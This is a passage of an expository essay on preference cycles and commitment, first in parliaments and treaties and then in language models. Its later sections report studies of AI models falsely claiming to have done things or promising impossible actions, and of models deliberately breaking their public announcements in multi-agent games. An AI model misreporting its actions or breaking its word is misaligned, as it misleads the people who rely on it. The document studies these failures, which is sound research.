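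The neighbour can guard against turnover by winning the opposition's support for the treaty before signing, and against a lobby by negotiating terms the lobby can accept. Neither precaution prevents a cycle, in which a majority for leaving exists from the start.

### What steadies a group

*The Logical Space of Democracy* (List 2011) shows that for all but the simplest decisions, no procedure can accommodate every combination of views, follow majorities, and always reach consistent results, though a procedure can meet any two of these requirements. A country whose parties disagree as much as Red, Green and Blue can make its policy more consistent by restricting what a majority may do.

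One restriction is to let someone control the agenda. If the parliament votes on two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which two come first. It also depends on whether the parties vote for the policy they prefer at each stage or look ahead, as Bo did with the outsider's offers.

| First vote | Winner then faces | Result without foresight | Result with foresight |
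|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality or consultation | Pact | Pact | Neutrality |
| Pact or consultation | Neutrality | Neutrality | Consultation |
| Pact or neutrality | Consultation | Consultation | Pact |

In the first row, Green prefers consultation to neutrality. But if it looks ahead, it sees that consultation would lose to the pact in the second vote, so it helps neutrality win the first. The chair can get any of the three results whether or not the parties look ahead, but has to know how they will vote. The neighbour is therefore safe only while the chair wants the pact, and should care a lot about who becomes the next chair.

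If every party can veto a policy change, Red can keep the country in the pact indefinitely, whoever sets the agenda. A less drastic rule requires more than two-thirds of the votes to replace one policy with another, which prevents cycles among three policies. A voter with a transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so average support for them can't exceed two-thirds. With four policies, the same argument gives a threshold of three-quarters.

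These protections have to apply to leaving a treaty as well as joining it. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without a Senate vote. In 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Vetoes also have a drawback for both partners, because they make a treaty harder to sign and harder to amend when circumstances change.

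A formal treaty can also remove a cycle by giving the country more to lose from withdrawing, much as deposits and penalties can for individuals. Suppose leaving the pact would damage the country's reputation so much that Green, once the country has joined, would rather stay in than become neutral. Red and Green then prefer the pact to neutrality, outvoting Blue, and Red and Blue still prefer it to consultation, outvoting Green, so the pact is a Condorcet winner. Only one party has to change its ranking of two policies. Ratification helps for the same reason if it makes the promise more public and therefore more damaging to break.

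Parliament can't always provide this protection by voting to bind itself. Suppose the country is neutral and someone proposes the consultation agreement, which Red and Green prefer to neutrality. Once it was in force, Red and Blue would turn it into a pact. Green foresees this and joins Blue in voting against it, so the country stays neutral. Green would change its vote if parliament first promised never to upgrade the agreement. But Red and Blue would vote to drop that promise, and Green and Blue would then prefer neutrality. Votes on the promise therefore cycle in the same way as votes on the policies. Here the cycle keeps the country from signing an agreement that a majority wants.

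*Collective Commitment* gives a general condition under which such promises are useless. If power is distributed the same way when the group decides whether to commit and when it makes the later decisions, any commitment it can agree on leads to the result it would have reached anyway. Commitment can help when this condition fails, for example because preferences are time-inconsistent. A parliament of people like Lena could therefore gain from binding itself, but Red, Green and Blue need a rule that gives someone a veto, or an outside party that can impose a penalty.

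### Punishing the leader instead of the state

The neighbour could aim its punishment at whoever broke the treaty. McGillivray and Smith's *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two countries whose leaders choose whether to cooperate. After each round, the citizens of each country can keep their leader or accept a loss to replace them.

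Under McGillivray and Smith's strategy, a leader cooperates unless one of the two current leaders has ever defected while the other side cooperated. If either has, both defect until the guilty leader leaves office. The citizens replace a guilty leader, and cooperation then resumes. A leader who cheats therefore risks losing office, and the citizens have a reason to remove that leader even if they welcomed the cheating at the time.

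Let v be the value of a round in office to the leader, and k the cost to the citizens of replacing the leader. With the payoffs from the first section, defecting gains the leader one point now and forfeits v in every later round. The citizens, if they keep a guilty leader, lose one point in every later round. The strategy works if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + v) and k ≤ δ/(1 − δ).

Ordinary grim trigger requires δ ≥ 1/2. McGillivray and Smith calculate that if office is worth 10 points a round, the first condition requires only δ ≥ 1/11. But at δ = 1/11, the second condition limits k, the citizens' loss from replacing a leader, to a tenth of a point. Impatient citizens won't give up much to restore future cooperation, so the second condition is often the stricter one.

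| Cost of replacing a leader (k) | Lowest δ for cooperation, if v = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 or more | 0.50, as under grim trigger |

The strategy makes cooperation possible at lower discount factors only when k is below 1. In exactly those cases, the citizens would gain if their leader cheated and they then replaced the leader, because they would get 2 − k in that round instead of 1. The leader refuses to cheat because only the leader would lose office. If the citizens could compensate the leader, they would all gain from cheating. McGillivray and Smith point out that other countries would then stop cooperating. A leader who is about to retire creates a similar problem, because the threat of removal is a weak deterrent.

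Even when k is above 1, sufficiently patient citizens will replace a guilty leader, and cooperation can then restart, whereas under grim trigger it never does. Where removing the leader is too difficult for citizens, the other side may have to wait for the leader to die. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in 1999, they quickly offered the new regime money and trade, although his son changed few policies.

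The strategy requires the neighbour to know which side defected first and whether it did so deliberately, because otherwise a cooperative leader would lose office over a single mistake. The neighbour must also know who was responsible and whether a replaced leader still rules through a successor. Both countries must be able to remove their leaders easily enough. If either can't, the strategy sustains cooperation only under the same conditions as ordinary grim trigger.

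McGillivray and Smith assume that each country has one clearly identified leader and citizens with identical preferences, so majority cycles can't arise in their model. In the three-party parliament, Green and Blue might cancel the pact against the prime minister's wishes. Replacing the prime minister would leave the same parties with the same rankings, so the next government could lose the same vote. The threat would still be useful if the prime minister controlled the agenda, because it would give them a strong reason to keep neutrality from coming to a vote.

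## How consistent the preferences of language models are

A language model's choices could form a cycle for the same reason that a parliament's do. The model writes by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next word is and choosing one. It learned to do this from the writing of millions of people who disagree with each other, so its choices may not follow a single ranking. Researchers test this much as Tversky tested his students, by asking the model to choose between pairs of options. In these tests, a model's "preference" is only its tendency to choose one option over another, whether or not it wants anything.

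### From choices to preferences

In a typical experiment, researchers describe two outcomes to a model and ask which it prefers. They repeat the question many times because models usually pick their words partly at random (sampling). They also swap the order of the outcomes because many models tend to favor an option because of its position in the prompt (position bias). If the researchers used only one order, a model that always picks the first option would seem to have a firm preference. When they use both orders equally often, it picks each outcome half the time.

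The share of times that the model picks A over B is an estimate of P(A,B), the probability of that choice. The experimenters can then count how often three options form a cycle, or they can fit a utility model. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives A and B scores a and b and assumes that

P(A,B) = 1/(1 + e^(b − a)).

A computer finds the scores that best match the choices. It will find scores even if the choices contain many cycles, so the experimenters also have to check how well the scores fit.

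Since the choices vary, the experimenters need a definition of transitivity that allows for variation. There are two standard ones, and both apply when P(A,B) and P(B,C) are at least 1/2:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).

Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The table shows how often it then has to pick A over C.

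| Condition | A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Mixture of transitive rankings | At least 70% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 90% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 97% |

An agent has a single noisy ranking if each option has one score and the agent adds independent random errors to the scores whenever it chooses. Any such agent satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A's lead over C is larger than its lead over B, so the agent must pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B. If a model picks A over C only 75% of the time, and A over B more often than that, it can't have a single noisy ranking, but it could be switching between several rankings.

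Choices can fit a mixture of rankings without satisfying weak stochastic transitivity, as with Jim's adviser in the first section, whose majority choices form a cycle. Choices can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without fitting any mixture, as with Bob's adviser in the same section.

Some inconsistencies appear only when a model chooses among more than two options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also examines whether the odds of choosing A over B stay the same when a third option, clearly worse than both, is added. If the odds change, an outsider could influence the model's choice just by adding a bad option.

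### Consistency and capability

Research on this question largely starts from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika and colleagues (2025). They asked models to choose between descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and fitted a utility model to the answers. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. But the models only stated their preferences, and their choices had no consequences.

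Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten developers make choices and carry them out. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model chose which of two questions to answer, mostly taken from Quora. In another, it chose between two professional tasks from the GDPval collection. It named its choice and then started work.

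Many of the preferences were strong. For a typical model, the gap between its favourite and least favourite types of question was large enough to predict its choice 97% of the time. Cycles were less common in more capable models. On the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's capability score and its rate of cycles was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect downward trend and 0 no trend.

Some of these cycles came from position bias. A model that chose at random between the options in each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. A model that always picked the first option would produce cycles at the same rate, since the experimenters randomised which option came first.

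Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the strongly biased models, those that would pick the option in their favoured position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. On the Quora questions, the correlation for the remaining 14 models was −0.60, so most of the trend remained. The correlation between the models' ranks on the two measures weakened more, from −0.65 to −0.43, and was no longer significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation for the remaining 13 models was only −0.25, not significantly different from zero.

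The trend may also partly reflect reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers. The six least capable models in the sample did not reason, while the six most capable either always did or could choose to. The reasoning models also had less position bias. Given two equally attractive options on the Quora questions, a reasoning model with the average bias would pick the one in its favoured position 63% of the time, compared with 79% for the other models. On the professional tasks, the figures are 64% and 92%.

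Wang and colleagues prefer the result for all 20 models, because a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whether or not position bias caused them. That is reasonable for describing a model's behaviour, but the cause matters to a partner, who can detect position bias by asking again with the options swapped. Swapping the options wouldn't remove a cycle like Bo's, because Bo makes the same choices in any order.

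### One noisy ranking or several

A model's inconsistent choices may come from several rankings rather than from random errors around one. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether any single ranking with random errors could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. Each model compared 50 jokes by how funny they were, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. It also chose which of two people a runaway car should hit, using 50 kinds of people from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings.

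Under strong stochastic transitivity, a model that tends to choose A over B and B over C must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues measured how far models fell short of this requirement for each set of three options. They then compared the average shortfall with that of choices simulated from a single noisy ranking, which was fitted to the data as closely as possible. The real shortfall was significantly larger for almost every model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

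To rule out wording and position as causes, they repeated the test for each combination of one wording and one order, and still found significant violations. But fixing the order doesn't remove the effect of position bias. Suppose a model ranks C above B and B above A, and its bias towards the first option is strong enough to override one step in this ranking but not two. If the prompts always list the options alphabetically, the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The employer in the first section had a cycle for a similar reason, because she used experience to decide when test scores were close.

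The violations also appear in data that combine both orders, and averaging over the orders would remove the effect of a constant position bias. But those data also combine the four wordings, each of which could produce a different ranking. A test that keeps the wording fixed and averages over the orders would deal with both problems.

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models switch between several rankings. In their statistical model, one of up to five rankings is drawn at random for each choice. The language model then either picks an option at random or follows a Bradley–Terry model for that ranking. On the Moral Machine choices, they inferred more than one ranking for every model except Gemma 4 31B. They describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", but only to explain its choices, and they don't claim to have found the members inside it.

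Chawla and colleagues held back some of the pairs and found that, for most models and tasks, several rankings predicted the choices on those pairs at least as accurately as a single ranking. The improvement was largest for the Moral Machine and half-life tasks, and small or absent for the joke and population tasks.

But the use of several rankings doesn't seem to explain all the violations. The table compares two of their results for half-lives. The second column shows the median shortfall beyond what one noisy ranking would produce, when the wording and order are fixed. The third shows how many rankings they inferred from all the choices together. This number needn't be whole, because rankings the model rarely uses count for less.

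| Model | Extra shortfall, in percentage points | Rankings inferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7.7 | 1.0 |

OLMo has the largest violations but only one inferred ranking, so something other than multiple rankings must be causing them, possibly position bias. The high numbers of rankings inferred for DeepSeek and Qwen are uncertain, because the method was less accurate on simulated data with five rankings than with four or fewer.

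Different rankings also don't always mean different values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B puts it 3rd among the 50 cities in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in its main one. This looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could also look like several rankings. For example, if a model sometimes gives more weight to age, its scores for all the children will rise together.

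### Rankings of moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short descriptions in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked them to answer "1" or "2" to show which was worse. They read the probabilities that each model assigned to these two tokens (the units of text that a model produces, often whole words) instead of sampling many answers. To do this, they had to turn reasoning off and leave out models whose probabilities aren't available, such as Anthropic's Claude.

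The seven principles, which included physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, make 21 pairs. Each model judged all the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

| Test | All models, sets that passed out of 60 | GPT-5.2, sets that passed out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 36 | 10 |
| One ranking, followed with at least 90% probability on every pair | 8 | 6 |
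| Mixture of rankings | 13 | 5 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the models' rankings are weak or unstable. But 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. If a model's majority choice on each of the 21 pairs were a coin toss, the choices would form a ranking only about 0.24% of the time. The tests are also strict, because a whole set fails if any three of its seven principles violate the condition.

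The effect of order is more worrying. Swapping the descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one case, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven with one order and the second least bad with the other.

Averaging hid most of this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its individual sets did.

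| | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Fits a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | No |
| Second set | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | No |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |

In the first set, the model picks A over C too rarely to fit a mixture, and in the second it does so too often. Averaging the sets cancels out these errors, but no single prompt produces the average choices. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averaged data matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

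### How far these results conflict

Chawla and colleagues favour several rankings over one, while Wasson and colleagues found that one ranking fits more often than a mixture. Much of this disagreement comes from their different definitions of "fit". Chawla and colleagues reject a single ranking with independent errors, which has to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 75% fails that test but passes Wasson and colleagues' weak test. Chawla and colleagues also use "random utility" to mean one noisy ranking, while Wasson and colleagues use it to mean a mixture of rankings.

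The studies also use different standards for a mixture. Chawla and colleagues test whether several rankings predict choices better than one, even if the fit is imperfect, while Wasson and colleagues test whether a mixture of rankings could produce the exact choice probabilities. Chawla and colleagues also combine wordings and orders before inferring the rankings, which can make choices look more like a mixture than they are under any single wording and order.

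These differences may not explain all of the disagreement, because the studies also used different models and tasks. Chawla and colleagues used models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, some with reasoning, while Wasson and colleagues used several larger commercial models without reasoning. Running both analyses on the same choices would show how much of the disagreement remains.

Wang and colleagues' more favourable findings mostly concern the trend across models, so each model could still be considerably inconsistent. GPT-5.2's results on moral principles fit the trend, but five models are too few to confirm it. Wang and colleagues also cite Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

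### Where the inconsistency could come from

The evidence for some causes is much stronger than for others.

| Possible cause | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Measured | Swapping the options changes many choices |
| Wording | Measured | Paraphrasing a question can change the answer |
| Sampling | Measured | Many choice probabilities are well short of 0 or 1 |
| Several learned rankings | Inferred | They often predict choices better than one ranking |
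| Training on cyclic judgements | Conjectured | Pooled human judgements can be cyclic, but nobody has traced a model's cycle to them |

Experimenters can measure the first three directly by changing the prompt or reading the probabilities. For wording, *SaGE* (2024) compared models' answers to differently worded moral questions with the same meaning and found that even the best models of the time were inconsistent. Changing the sampling method didn't help, and more accurate models weren't necessarily more consistent. These models are now old.

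If the inconsistency comes only from sampling, cycles should be rare in a model with firm preferences. Suppose a model ranks three options and follows that ranking 95% of the time on each pair. If it chooses once for each pair, its three choices will form a cycle about 5% of the time. If it follows the ranking 99% of the time, they will form a cycle about 1% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that models learn several rankings because they train on text by people with incompatible values and on feedback from people who judge differently. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't connected any of the rankings to the training data. Wang and colleagues had no access to models that had only learned to predict text, so they couldn't tell which stage of training produced the preferences they found.

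The last cause in the table can arise in training, because developers commonly train models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, point out that such judgements can be intransitive when pooled, even if each person's are transitive, as in the three-party parliament. But developers usually first train a reward model on the pooled judgements, rather than training the language model on them directly. The reward model gives each response a single score, and single scores can't represent a cycle.

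In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a reward model that can represent cyclic preferences by adding a cyclic part to the usual difference between two scores. Bo's preferences from the section on stable agreements can illustrate the idea.

| Comparison | Strength of Bo's preference | Part from scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
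| C over A | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B and C have equal scores, one point above A's, and the cyclic part adds two points to each preference in the cycle. An ordinary reward model would leave out the cyclic part, so training a language model with that reward model should tend to remove a cycle in the judgements rather than pass it on.

Some newer methods, including Huang and colleagues', train a model to give responses that no alternative beats on average, without using a single score. If the pooled judgements form a cycle, the solution is a maximal lottery, so training would push the model towards choosing randomly among good responses. The model might then look erratic, but this training wouldn't give it a stable cycle like Bo's.

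### Whether next-word prediction makes cycles inevitable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that the inconsistency comes from how language models work and that training cannot remove it. An agent that is unsure how much it values its options can average the possible values of each and choose the option with the highest average. A language model instead gives the most likely answer when asked which option it prefers, and Goldstein thinks these answers are bound to form cycles.

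He assumes that the model's probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they depend on what sentences mean and are consistent with each other. For preferences, this means the model assigns a probability to each possible ranking and uses those probabilities to answer every question comparing two options. The table shows his example and another in which every ranking has a nonzero probability.

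| Ranking, best first | Goldstein's example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In Goldstein's example, the model answers "A" with probability 0.6 when it compares A with B, because A is above B in the first and fifth rankings. It also answers "B" against C and "C" against A with probability 0.6 each. If the model always gives the more likely answer, it has a preference cycle, and an outsider could run a money pump on it.

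If the model samples its answers instead, it will complete the cycle only about 22% of the time (0.6³) when someone offers each trade once. But Goldstein points out that sampling also makes cycles possible in more cases. Any two different rankings are enough, because the model can answer some questions from one ranking and the rest from the other.

The example shows only that cycles can happen. In the second example, the model prefers A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.6, and A to C with probability 0.7. If it always gives the more likely answer, its preferences are transitive, even though it is unsure among all six rankings. The same is true whenever one ranking has a probability above one half, because the more likely answer then always follows that ranking. Goldstein acknowledges that the frequency of cycles depends on the model's uncertainty and on how much the possible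 rankings agree.

He expects this uncertainty to remain however much computing power developers use, because a good predictor of text has to allow for many possible continuations. Wasson and colleagues' results suggest that the uncertainty can become small for some choices. GPT-5.2 followed one ranking with at least 90% probability on all 21 pairs in half of its sets. In 36 of the 60 sets, always giving the more likely answer would have produced no cycle among the seven principles. The models may still have cycles among other options, so these results don't show that their preferences are transitive in general.

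The results also cast doubt on Goldstein's assumption. The choices of a semantically coherent model, as he describes it, would fit a mixture of rankings, but only 13 of the 60 sets did. Such a model would also give the same answer regardless of the order of the options. Current models therefore seem to be inconsistent partly for reasons that his argument leaves out. Goldstein would reply that breaking the assumption is itself a failure of rationality. That may be right, but then the argument shows only that models must fall short of ideal rationality in some way, not that they must have preference cycles.

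Goldstein says his argument applies only when someone asks each question in a separate conversation. Within one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and make later ones agree with them. If it has chosen A over B and B over C, it can then choose A over C, as a resolute chooser would. But another conversation with the same model may start with different answers and settle on a different ranking. He therefore suggests that each conversation may create its own agent.

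Goldstein also suggests that if an AI system with inconsistent preferences became dangerous, people might be able to use money pumps to take away its resources. As with Bo, this would work best on a system that has stable cycles and hasn't learned to refuse trades. People could also exploit a harmless system with the same weakness.

### When inconsistency is justified

Most tests treat any inconsistency as a fault. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six meanings of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency in each sense is sometimes justified and desirable. They think a model should normally be consistent but may depart from this for a recognisable moral or contextual reason, as long as it makes the reason clear. They call this being "reasonably morally inconsistent" and criticise recent benchmarks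 for treating consistency as always good.

In an example from *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a model treats equitable distribution as a strict obligation in one answer. In another, it says that the benefits may justify giving priority to high-traffic branches, even though this compromises equal access. The study uses formal logic to identify the two answers as inconsistent. But the prompts differed in how much they emphasised those benefits. If the second prompt gave a good reason to make an exception, the mistake may have been calling the obligation strict in the first answer.

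Wasson and colleagues make a similar distinction. They leave it to moral experts to decide whether a model should rank principles differently when the violations are more severe, but they regard changes caused by the order of the options as undesirable. Stenseke and colleagues' standard leads to the same conclusion, since the order of two wrongs in a list is not a moral reason to change a judgment about which is worse.

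A stated reason also helps a partner. If a model's stated policy is to share information unless this would endanger someone, the partner can plan for the exception and check whether a refusal fits it. But a model can also give a plausible reason for a choice that depended on the order of the options or on random sampling. The partner can swap the options or ask again in a new conversation to test whether the same reason still leads to the same choice.

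## Whether inconsistent AI systems keep agreements

Suppose the assistant on a village hall's website promises Ruth on Monday to hold the hall for her until Friday. On Wednesday the company that runs the website replaces the language model behind the assistant with a newer one. On Thursday, in a separate conversation, the assistant rents the hall to someone else. It isn't clear who broke the promise, because "the assistant" could mean several things.

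### Who made the promise

A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and all copies of the model share them. The table compares the weights with three other candidates for Ruth's partner.

| If Ruth's partner is | The promise covers | Did the partner break it? |
|---|---|---|
| The old model's weights | Every copy of that model, in every conversation | No, a different model let the hall |
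| One conversation | The rest of Ruth's conversation | No, it happened in another conversation |
| The assistant as a character | Any model that plays the assistant | Yes |
| The company's product | The model, its tools and the company's records | Yes |

*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversational memory, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which persists even though no single machine holds it. According to the post, another philosopher, Birch, denies that a consistent persona running through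 such a thread amounts to a persisting partner.

Ruth can mostly ignore this dispute. She needs a partner that can still act on Friday and would lose something if it didn't. The company meets both conditions, but a single conversation may meet neither. Suppose an agent cares only about the points it gets within one conversation. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, grim trigger then deters it from defecting only if the chance of another round in that conversation is at least 1/2. Nothing deters it in a round it knows is the last. Ruth could refuse to deal with every copy of a model once one copy had cheated her, but this would deter a copy only if it cared what happened to the others.

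Which partner she chooses also determines whose record she should check. If the company replaces its model every few months, the old model's kept promises are weak evidence about the new one, much as one government's record is weak evidence about the next. The record of the booking system, which may not have changed in years, could be better evidence.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Some promises fail for reasons unrelated to preferences. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" usually won't run again until the user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests of this kind, such as to remember an allergy or to say when a software test had finished. They varied the model's tools and whether the prompt explained what the model could do after the conversation.

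With no tools and no explanation, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters promised something impossible or claimed to have already done it in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in only 4.4%, although it also judged its own replies. It mostly avoided this by declining or asking questions. Every model sometimes promised an action without calling the tool that would have carried it out.

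Giving the smaller models a short paragraph of facts, including "You run only when the user sends a message", nearly halved their failures when they had no way to act on the request. It made no difference when they had a scheduling tool, because they still didn't always use it. A checker that caught bad replies and had the model rewrite them worked better than either this paragraph or stricter instructions.

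A model with perfectly consistent preferences would make the same empty promises if it were wrong about what it could do. An inconsistent model can keep a promise by calling the right tool immediately. Once it has set a reminder, the scheduler will send it regardless of what the model would choose the next day. If Ruth's assistant had entered her booking in a calendar that refuses double bookings, the change of model wouldn't have mattered.

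### Announcements before a game

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models kept their word when they could, using one-off games for three to five players. In each prompt, they told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3 30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5 at 63.9%.

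These figures don't measure how often models break promises in general. The experimenters chose the announcements and tested every possible combination, including some that no sensible player would make. The prompts also told the model to maximise its own payoff. In one game, volunteering scores 0, while not volunteering scores 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does. If the model and one other player have both announced that they will volunteer, the model gains a point by backing out, and nobody loses as long as the other player volunteers. The models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

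Shi and colleagues asked each question five times and counted the most common answer. This gives a clear result for each scenario but hides inconsistent choices, because a model that kept its word in three of five runs would count as having kept it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues found in *When Agents Lie* (2026) that models also break their own announcements. They had groups of five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose its action privately. The researchers ran each of 126 combinations of game and group 20 times. The table gives the range across six games when all five agents used the same model.

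| Model | Fewest announcements broken | Most announcements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

Much of this pattern fits the incentives. In the Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so a player who does less than the others expect usually earns less. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. But if all five order it, each gets 2 points instead of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap dish.

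The agents' private plans also suggest that most of the breaches were deliberate. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the plan. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, at 4.5%. The models wrote these plans when asked, so the plans may not reflect what caused their choices. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have led the agent to think that these could differ.

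A broken announcement doesn't always hurt the other players. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, close to the most the group could get. A partner who had noticed the pattern could have relied on them to order the cheap dish.

Llama did much worse in groups with other models. It chose as if the others' announcements were commitments, while GPT and Claude usually ordered the expensive dish whatever anyone had announced. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

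GPT and Claude became more honest with practice in a game of contributions to a shared pool. They broke nearly every announcement in the first round but no more than about one in ten by the end. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, GPT's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% to over 30%. A short trial would therefore have led a prospective partner to trust both models too little in the first game and GPT too much in the second.

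Earlier work on repeated games looked at cooperation without announcements. According to Shi and colleagues, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata and others, 2023) found that GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after one bad experience, as a grim trigger player would. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, in which repeated play led to cooperation that deteriorated when the other players varied.

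In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate freely and then write secret orders for their armies. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had language models play the game and compared France's promises with its later orders. The models most often broke promises of support and of joint attacks. Both are promises to act, so a player can break them by doing nothing or by using the army elsewhere. The mix of promises also differed between models. Nearly half of Kimi K2's were offensive, so an overall betrayal rate would partly reflect what each model chose to promise.

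None of the experiments on announcements measured how consistent the models' preferences were, so they don't show whether models with fewer cycles keep more promises. They may not, because more capable models tended to have fewer cycles in the experiments described in the last section, yet GPT-5 broke more than twice as many announcements here as Qwen3 30B. A proper test would measure both in the same models. Each model could choose between pairs of outcomes of a game, with each pair shown in both orders, and then make an announcement and play.

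### How small errors add up

Even an agent that nearly always complies can fail to keep a long agreement. If it complies with probability 0.98 at each of 20 independent decisions, it complies with all 20 with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. Over 100 decisions, the probability is about 0.13. To have a 90% chance of complying with all 20, it needs a probability of about 0.995 at each.

This changes a great deal if the errors are correlated. In every row of the table, the agent breaches the agreement in 2% of its decisions on average.

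| How the errors arise | Chance of no breach in 20 decisions | Average number of breaches when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each decision | 67% | 1.2 |
| 5% of runs go wrong, with a 40% chance of a breach at each decision | 95% | 8 |
| 2% of runs go wrong, with a breach at every decision | 98% | 20 |

Errors might cluster like this if the agent sometimes misreads the agreement at the start and then acts on the misreading. Clustering gives the partner flawless performance more often but makes the failures much worse. If the partner can tolerate one breach, independent errors are barely worse than clustered ones, because the chance of at most one breach is 94% in the first row and 95% in the second.

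Majority voting among copies of a model helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose three copies vote on each decision, and each copy is wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time, and the chance of making 20 decisions without an error rises from 67% to about 98%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 67%. Copies share their weights and often their instructions, so a partner shouldn't assume that their errors are independent.

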